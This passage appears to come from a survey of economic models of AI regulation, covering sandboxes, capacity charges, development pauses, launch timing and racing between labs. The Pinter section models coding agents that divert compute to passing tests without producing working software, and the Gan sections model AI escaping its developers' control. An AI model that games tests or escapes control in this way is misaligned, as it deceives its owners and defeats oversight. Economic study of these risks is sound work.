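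In the proof, a firm switches to the new technology as soon as it expects to break even. Because it ignores part of the damage, switching at that point would still lower expected welfare, so a slightly longer delay raises welfare. For the same reason, a short ban on use in every sector is better than no regulation in this model. A long ban may not be, because the technology eventually becomes worth using everywhere. The theorem doesn't specify how long a ban can last before it is worse than no regulation.

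The sandbox is a coarse form of targeting. The regulator only needs to know which sectors lie above the line, not how harmful each sector is or how much of the harm firms bear. But she then releases all the sectors above the line on the same day, though some are much more dangerous than others. Sectors below the line still switch too early.

A common tax can delay those sectors, so a tax combined with a sandbox does better than either alone. When the private order is the exact reverse of the social order, the best sandbox is at least as good as any common tax, because the regulator could always draw the line low enough to make every sector wait until the date it would have entered under the tax.

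Acemoglu and Lensman think their results support the approach of the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. They also think regulators should update such rules as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about the risks. In their model, the right cutoff moves every year, so a list of banned uses that nobody revises would lose much of its value.

### When AI agents divert computing capacity

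In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, holding back one sector has no effect on how much harm another does. Pinter drops that assumption. He starts with a single sector, where a coding agent might, for example, divert computing capacity to passing tests without producing software that works. An agent with capacity $A$ chooses the amount it diverts, $b$, to maximise

$$m\,\Pi(A - b) + f(b)$$

where $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, $m$ is the share of it that the firm expects to keep, and $f(b)$ is the agent's reward from diversion. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

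Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. If they all divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, and agents return some capacity to it. Risk has the opposite effect. As diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, firms expect to keep less of their profit, but the agent's reward from diversion is unaffected, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive.

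Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare under three conditions. Agents must be diverting some capacity, investors must have chosen the amount of capacity in a competitive market, and the risk feedback must be below one, which means that each extra unit of diversion leads, through higher risk, to less than one further unit. The effect of extra capacity on welfare, $W_A$, is then the sum of three negative terms:

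$$W_A = \underbrace{\mathcal{P}}_{\text{price}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{F}}_{\text{incentive}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{direct risk}}$$

The price term arises because each investor takes wages as given. When all of them expand together, they bid up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single investor expected. The loss to society comes from this extra diversion, not from the higher wage itself, since workers receive what owners pay.

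The incentive term covers the effect of risk on production. More capacity leads to more diversion and a higher chance of a common loss, which gives agents another reason to neglect useful work. The direct-risk term covers the higher chance of losing what the economy produces. An investor ignores both because one firm's capacity barely changes total capacity.

In Pinter's numerical illustration, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 units of utility but brings society a benefit of only 0.141. The optimal cut of 14 per cent comes from this illustration, whereas the theorem guarantees a gain only if the cut is small enough.

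Part of the case for a cut does not depend on catastrophe. If the risk of a common loss were fixed, the incentive and direct-risk terms would disappear, but the price term would remain. When firms hire workers before the agents allocate capacity, the price term also disappears, and only the link between diversion and risk justifies a cut. If feedback is above one, the result reverses and a small expansion raises welfare.

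### A charge that helps in one sector and hurts in another

With two sectors, even a small cut can be a mistake. In Pinter's two-sector model, the final product combines software and consumer devices. Extra AI capacity in devices raises the price of software, which draws the software agents back to useful work. Pinter proves a condition under which this reduces total diversion. He also proves that when agents in at least one sector are diverting, expansion must raise total diversion in at least one of the two sectors, so adding capacity everywhere does not solve the problem.

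In his numerical example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents about a quarter of 1 per cent. The table shows the effects of introducing a small charge per unit of capacity, as rates of change per unit of the charge. The government returns the revenue to households.

| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
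| Software only | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices only | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both sectors | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on devices cuts capacity where agents divert hardly any. It also makes software less scarce, so agents in software divert more. The common charge gains about 0.028 from the cut in software and loses about 0.005 from the cut in devices. It is better than no charge, but a charge on software alone is better than the common charge. A charge on software with a small subsidy for devices would be better still, at about 0.036.

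These effects are small. In Pinter's example, a common charge of about a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity is worth as much to households as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption. The advantage of sparing devices comes mostly from production. The price term makes up about 94 per cent of the welfare gain from extra device capacity, so lower risk contributes very little.

The example may also exaggerate how much agents divert. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values for his one-sector economy, and their central answers implied that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity. Those answers are guesses rather than data, but they are far below the 61 per cent in the example.

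Pinter tried 27 combinations of the agents' reward parameters. Extra device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them. It reduced total diversion in 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gain in production was worth more than the added risk. But if buyers can replace software with devices easily enough, the price of scarce software rises too little to curb diversion by its agents. A small cut in any sector where agents divert then raises welfare, as in the one-sector model.

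A rule about how firms divide their spending may work better across sectors than a rule about capacity. Pinter extends the model so that owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. He proves that shifting a small amount of spending from capacity to verification raises welfare if risk feedback is below one and owners have already chosen the privately best amounts of both. This holds in any sector where agents divert, even one where extra capacity would do good. Requiring more verification without cutting capacity is less reliable, because the extra useful work raises wages and weakens agents' incentive to do such work.

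Pinter warns that setting a different rate for each sector would require precise estimates of his model's parameters, which nobody has. A common charge requires less information, and a small one raised welfare in all 27 of his combinations. In the main example, charging only the right sector raises welfare by 0.029 per unit of the charge, and charging only the wrong sector lowers it by 0.007. The common charge raises welfare by 0.022, whether or not the regulator knows which sector is which. She would have to pick the right sector slightly more than four times in five for charging one sector to do better on average.

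## What does a general pause gain, and what does it cost?

Unlike the permanent full halt in the two-developer example, a pause only postpones the benefits of AI, so it may be worthwhile if AI becomes safer in the meantime. But it delays careful developers as well as careless ones, and it doesn't reduce the danger from models that already exist.

### When does waiting reduce risk?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single lab that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is

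$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the lab's best model and $S$ is its stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$, the *state hazard*, is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability. The other term in the bracket is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It equals the danger per unit of capability gained, $k(F)$, multiplied by the pace of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves them.

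A pause temporarily stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues, and the lab still has to take the same steps later. Suppose the current model has a hazard of 0.01 a month, and the step to its successor has a hazard of 0.2. If the lab learns nothing during a ten-month pause, the total hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If safety research cuts both hazards by a tenth each month, the state hazard during the pause adds up to about 0.06 and the step hazard falls to 0.07, for a total of 0.13.

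Gan derives a general test. A short pause lowers the total hazard if

$$mA > w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained per month, $A$ is the hazard still ahead and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. In the small example, research has to remove about 5 per cent of the hazard each month for the pause to help.

Gan applies the test to the AI Futures Project's scenario, which he also used for his figures on racing. In it, full-speed development takes 18 months from the point when AI can do all of software engineering, and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan assumes that each month of it removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. He chose that figure so that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute, would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is therefore an input to the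 model, taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a system of outside safety assessments could achieve.

The first model in this scenario is nearly harmless, with a hazard of 0.002 a month, while the remaining hazard is 1.39. An early pause would therefore help even if a month of research removed only 0.2 per cent of later hazard. By the end, the existing model is very dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce. From month 15.9, another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes if the lab keeps its usual level of safety research.

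When safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually makes things worse. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of compute, which stretches development from 18 to 30 months. If nothing is learned, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even with no learning. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the lab resumes with four times as much and gets through the dangerous later stages faster. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the chance by 7.7 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that a given step is equally dangerous at any speed. If quick steps are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

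### When should a pause start, and how long must it last?

Gan next compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its research compute to safety. After the pause, the lab follows its original path with a one-year delay. The best date depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether knowledge gained from early models still applies to later ones.

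| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best starting month | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

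Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, pausing immediately is only three points worse than waiting, or six points worse if development takes 36 months at full speed. In this scenario, pausing too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late.

Instead of fixing the length of a pause, a regulator could set a ceiling on the monthly hazard and let the lab take as long as it needs. Gan's ceiling is about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 per cent each. Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. The shortest time in which the lab can learn enough to comply is

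$$T \geq \frac{\ln[h(1)/\bar{c}]}{m_{\max}} \approx \frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

Here $h(1)$ is the final model's state hazard, $\bar{c}$ is the ceiling and $m_{\max}$ is the fastest possible learning, when all compute goes to safety research. The lab cannot shorten this by reordering the work, because it needs the knowledge before it can run the final model safely.

Gan combines the ceiling with a deadline. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about a year. That allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

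An ordinary pause, after which the lab goes back to spending 5 per cent of its compute on safety, fails even at the assumed productivity. It would also have to last 17.2 months (the match is a coincidence), and there are only 12 before the deadline.

A ceiling without a deadline can increase the total risk of catastrophe, because it lowers the monthly risk but makes the dangerous period much longer. When Gan cuts the assumed productivity to a quarter, the ceiling delays development by up to 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 95 per cent. Gan rescales the dangers in this case so that full-speed development still carries a 75 per cent risk.

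### What do customers lose?

One policy does meet both promises, but it is hard on customers. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

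Customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years but only 13 per cent of the value of the first five, because most of that value comes later, when models are better and compute is plentiful. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss is 43 per cent.

A regulator who could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed would need to take much less from customers. The policy of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then leaves customers 39 per cent of compute. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value and about half of two-year value. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 per cent.

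These losses ignore the possibility that a catastrophe ends the services altogether. If one would, giving up 4 per cent of five years' services is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about four percentage points, and here the policy lowers it by 67. Gan's feasibility limits stay the same if the full-speed risk is only 5 per cent and the ceiling is lowered to match. In that case, the same policy would roughly break even, counting only five years of services. To reject the policy because it gives up too much, someone would have to think that the risk is very small, that safety research is much weaker than Gan assumes, or that speed brings something far more valuable than ordinary services.

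### How much risk is worth accepting to avoid delay?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that faster AI development could save a great many lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and ageing.

He counts only people now alive, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability $x$ raises life expectancy if $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

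That startling number comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. Bostrom also considers launching later, once safety work has lowered the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the death rate now (1/40 a year), $m_1$ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1400) and $r$ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Below $p^*$, another year of waiting costs more years of life through ordinary deaths than it saves through safety.

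*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other catastrophes that could happen while the world waits. In this model, a planner who cares about humanity's survival would launch once safety work no longer improves the odds of survival faster than those other dangers reduce them.

The table applies both rules to illustrative numbers. In the last row, the full-speed risk and the productivity of safety research come from Gan's scenario.

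| What the planner cares about | Risk if launched now | Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, who could live 1,400 more years | 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| The same | 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| Living people, who would gain only 20 years | 50% | 10% | 20 years | 6% |
| Survival of humanity, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 50% | 10% | 38 years | 1% |
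| Living people, who could live 1,400 more years | 75% | 64% | 3 years | 2% |

The best time to launch is furthest away when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, it is better to launch at once because waiting achieves so little. A short wait is best when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

The best wait depends heavily on the promise of extremely long life. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the best wait rises from 9 years to 20. Caring about humanity's survival lengthens it to 38. Binder's own estimates suggested that even then, accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational.

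The last row suggests that Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. With Gan's inputs, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of more than three years, much longer than the 12 months of delay that Gan's deadline allows. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore favour a long pause if the risk is high and safety research works well.

In refining his analysis, Bostrom finds that the best delay is longer if each extra year of life is valued less than the one before. It is shorter if the worst off are given more weight, since the old and the sick have the least time left. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could lengthen the best delay considerably. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best timing also depends on important factors he leaves out.

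The economist Charles Jones studied a different trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, Jones's planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In a simplified version, another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction $g$ and risks everything with probability $\delta$. The planner should stop when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

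The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, where $u(c)$ is the wellbeing from consumption $c$. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money adds less to their wellbeing.

Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. The planner should stop AI development when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

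Jones found the same sensitivity, and also that people should tolerate far more risk if AI makes them richer and lowers death rates too. His model assumes a constant yearly risk, so a pause in the model delays growth without making AI safer. The model therefore can't be used to estimate what a pause would gain if safety research works.

### Pausing development or pausing deployment

Bostrom advises developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly, then pausing before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers could then study the actual system and perhaps use it to speed up their work. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that.

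Gan's baseline favours the opposite timing, with the pause at the start. The difference comes mostly from what each model treats as dangerous. In Bostrom's main model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a lab can safely study an unreleased system. In Gan's model, the hazard depends on how capable the lab's best system is, and time spent with a very capable system is dangerous. Just before full-speed development ends, keeping the latest system for one more month without advancing would carry a more than 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

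Bostrom's late pause is a deployment pause, so it removes dangers that come from wide use, such as crime or over-reliance on AI in important services. It protects much less against a system escaping its developers' control, which could happen during an internal test. Staff could also keep using the unreleased model to build its successor, so the step hazard would continue.

The two pauses also affect users differently. Under a deployment pause, users wait for models that already exist, while the company's own staff may use them. When the pause ends, users can move straight to the newest model. Under a development pause, there is no better model to release, but users keep the current one and may get more compute. In Gan's scenario, customers normally have 45 per cent of compute, and giving them all of it would immediately raise the value of their services by about half.

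A pause loses most of its safety benefit, however, if all the compute goes to customers. A 12-month development pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the lab moves its research compute to safety and then resumes at its full research share. The reduction is only 12 points when customers get all the compute. A regulator who halts capability research without saying how the freed compute should be used might get the smaller reduction.

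A complete halt to releases could slow safety learning too. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and gives the example of what a lab learns by studying its deployed models. A limited release would preserve some of that learning while exposing fewer people to harm. It would help less against a system that can escape, since one user might be enough for it to escape.

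Bostrom models the effect of testing systems before release. He assumes that a new system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and that its chance of failing a test equals its risk. The average risk is 50 per cent before testing. One pass at the outset would lower it to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. The best policy is then to release systems that keep passing and hold back those that keep failing, with no fixed end date, so the pause becomes a targeted rule.

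### How a pause can do more harm than good

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Gan prefers early pauses but does not account for this. If the public will accept only one pause, and most of the useful safety work needs the final system, an early pause could use up the only chance.

A slowdown can also fail to produce safety work. Bostrom fears that badly designed rules would bring paperwork and box-ticking that crowd out real research. In Gan's equation, $S$ would then hardly grow, and a long slowdown would mainly add months of state hazard.

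Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Gan finds that an early pause helps even if nothing is learned from it, but this result relies on AI catching up afterwards. The catching up is harmless in Gan's analysis only because faster progress is assumed not to make each step more dangerous. A regulator who doubts that assumption could also limit the pace after the pause, for example by allowing a lab to use only an eighth of its compute for capability research after a year's halt.

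Development may also move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. In the two-developer example, a pause that stopped only the careful developer would reduce welfare from 20 to −30, which is worse than a full halt. A pause that formally applies to all developers could have this effect if careless developers can evade it more easily than careful ones.

Finally, Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, especially if a worldwide regime left nowhere for development to continue. People would then lose the benefits for good. He suggests that a rule allowing development once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but thinks the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

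## Does competition between developers favour a common limit?

In the two-developer example, each developer chose its activity without regard to what the other did. When developers compete for the same market, rivalry gives each of them a reason to go faster that would disappear if they all slowed down together.

Suppose two identical labs compete for a market worth 100. If they develop at the same speed, each can expect half of it. If one goes fast and the other slow, the fast lab gets 80 and the slow one 20. Each lab that goes fast also creates a separate 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both labs lose everything. The table shows what a lab can expect.

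| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slow | 50 | 16 |
| Lab goes fast | 64 | 32 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then expects a payoff of 32, though each would get 50 if both went slow. A lab that slowed down alone would drop from 32 to 16. A limit that holds both labs to the slow speed makes both better off, and neither falls behind the other.

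### What one more month is worth to a lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how large this effect could be. His model has three identical labs, which all lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 per cent. The hazard follows the same equation as in his study of pauses.

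At racing speed, an extra month of delay by all three labs would lower the total hazard by about 0.083, which takes roughly two percentage points off the chance of catastrophe. A lab that delays alone achieves only a third of that reduction, which adds about 2.75 per cent to its expected payoff. But it loses 0.25 per cent because the prize would come later and 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the lab has no reason to slow down. If all three delay together, each gains 8.3 per cent and loses only 0.25 per cent, because no lab's chance of winning changes.

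In general, the two conditions for accepting another month of delay are

$$\underbrace{V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{racing lab}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{V \geq r}_{\text{common rule}}$$

where $V$ is the cut in total hazard if every lab takes a month longer, $N$ is the number of labs and $r$ is the monthly discount rate. The prize makes up a fraction $\pi$ of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half. The last term, $\kappa$, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 per cent instead of a third.

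He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chose the $\kappa$ that would make them do so, rather than estimating it from data. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
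| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with 25% of compute reserved for safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent nearly pauses development at first. But compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after 69 months each lab has almost 3,000 times as much, and 0.06 per cent of that is more than all the compute it started with. A government would have to enforce the rule for nearly six years, and throughout that time a lab that secretly arrived a month early would gain about 2.75 per cent and lose less than 0.1 per cent through the added risk. If the government will accept no more than a year's delay, the common rule achieves only 28 of the possible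 69 percentage points.

A common rule also brings a larger gain when more labs compete. In Gan's model, two racing labs would put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would put in all the compute not reserved for safety, and the chance would be 81 per cent. Under the common rule the chance is 5.8 per cent in each case, because Gan assumes that the total hazard depends on how fast the labs go, not on how many there are.

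### The contest and the externality

The labs race because they are competing for a prize and because each ignores some of the hazard that its own research adds (the hazard externality). Gan estimates how much each reason contributes by removing them one at a time. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed no longer helped a lab to win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

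The order matters so much because the two reasons strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take a given risk for a third of the reward it would otherwise require. A Pigouvian tax covering only the danger to other labs would therefore leave a good deal of racing, since each lab would still gain by taking the prize from its rivals.

When Gan refits the model so that racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 per cent. The contest explains 69 per cent of the gap between the two if he removes it before the externality and 20 per cent if he removes it after, an average of 44. In this lower-risk version of the model, the externality explains more of the gap on average.

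Below a racing risk of about 12 per cent, the labs in Gan's model would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a month's delay by all the labs would cut the total hazard by 0.63 per cent and lose them 0.25 per cent, so they would benefit from slowing down together. At 5 per cent, the hazard would fall by 0.31 per cent, and on the same figures the benefit would disappear at about 4 per cent. However, the labs count only their own losses, so the public could want a limit even when the labs did not.

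Open publication could remove both reasons. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and any lab that sped up would speed up all the others and bear the full danger of doing so. Gan proves that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. He accepts that real publication falls well short of this. Releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

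### Rules on safety spending and pledges by one lab

In Gan's model, requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than limiting speed does. If every lab must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent and leave none for customers. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's equations imply that the risk would have been about 46 per cent. Combining the same safety requirement with a common limit on research lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent.

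Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so in his model it would not slow the race.

A single lab that slows down alone achieves little more than a quarter of what a common rule would.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same share bound every lab |
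|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the restrained lab removes nearly all of the third of the hazard that it contributes. That alone would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 per cent, and the rivals' partial slowdown lowers it further to 57 per cent. The rivals slow down because their odds of winning have improved, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

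### How far do Gan's results carry over?

As in his study of pauses, Gan takes his main inputs from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation. The share of the gap due to the contest is fairly stable when he varies most of these inputs, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed risk.

The labs he considers are also identical, so treating them alike under a common rule loses nothing, whereas in the two-developer example it lost half the attainable gain. His results therefore can't show whether ending a race does enough good to justify restraining careful developers.

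The benchmark also leaves out what consumers lose by waiting. If society lost 0.75 per cent of the value at stake for each month of delay, instead of the labs' 0.25 per cent, the best common rule would last 55 months and leave a 12 per cent risk. At 2.75 per cent a month, which is a very high rate of loss, it would last about 37 months and leave a 33 per cent risk. These figures follow from Gan's condition for the common rule, with a higher $r$. So if the racing risk is anywhere near 75 per cent, even impatient consumers would want a much slower pace than the race produces.

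### When firms hold back without a regulator

Each of Gan's labs chooses a research share once and can't change it if a rival speeds up. If the two labs in the opening example could see each other and react at once, a lab thinking of going fast would expect its rival to follow. It would then compare the 50 from staying slow with 32, not 64, and would stay slow without a regulator.

Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms develop AI at speeds between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of safety, so firms that start level with safety can avoid danger by *pacing*, which means advancing at speed $g$. If either firm gets ahead, both face a hazard that may grow with the size of the gap.

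A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. When both race, profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$, and when both pace, they grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. For each unit of current profit, the two paths are worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda_{\text{eff}}}$$

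where $P$ is the value of pacing, $R$ is the value of racing and $r$ is the discount rate. The effective hazard, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing hazard the firms actually face. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} \geq (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing.

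In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, so the firms can sustain permanent pacing only if the hazard is at least 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, they can, because pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.34. At 0.3, racing is worth 0.43, and permanent pacing would break down because either firm could gain by racing for ever, whatever the other did.

A second cutoff, at $(1-g)\alpha$, determines whether racing can sustain itself. In this example it is 1. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth in its own profits without reducing the growth of its rival's profits. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

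| Effective hazard in the example | Behaviour that can sustain itself | Effect of a common limit at the pace of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Lowers the firms' expected profits |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Could move the firms from racing to pacing, which both prefer |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Adds little if the firms start level with safety |

In the lowest range, only harm to people other than the firms can justify a limit, and the model leaves out that harm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they took some of it into account.

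Competition most clearly favours a common limit in the middle range, where firms may be stuck in a race that neither wants. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that is level with safety, at a hazard of 0.9, faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of profit if it paces until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. A limit on both firms would solve this problem, and neither would want to break it once it expected the other to pace.

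In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. With a constant hazard, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. The leader prefers to keep racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because a pause would mean a long wait in which the danger continues and profits don't grow. Firms that would have kept to a safe pace from the start may therefore not return to one after a long race, and a limit that once needed little enforcement might need a great deal.

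### Hidden capabilities and distrust

Restraint of this kind depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's new model only when it is deployed, after a lag of $L$. A firm can race in secret during this lag and build a lead of $(1-g)L$. Its rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

Restraint can't be sustained at any lag if the hazard is too low for pacing to beat racing, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that still sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. These units can't be converted into calendar time, but the figures show how little secrecy it takes to undo restraint when the hazard is only just high enough to support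 it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as the research organisation METR. This might be an alternative to a common limit if firms already want to hold back together. Otherwise, a regulator would need much the same information to enforce a limit, because a lab can secretly break a limit on research as easily as an agreement with other firms.

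Firms that distrust each other may keep racing even when they have good information. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop, each of which fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, and disaster is certain. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or never stop. In that case, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping becomes possible again. A common limit with a fixed starting date would remove the question of who stops first, provided the firms believed that the regulator would enforce it.

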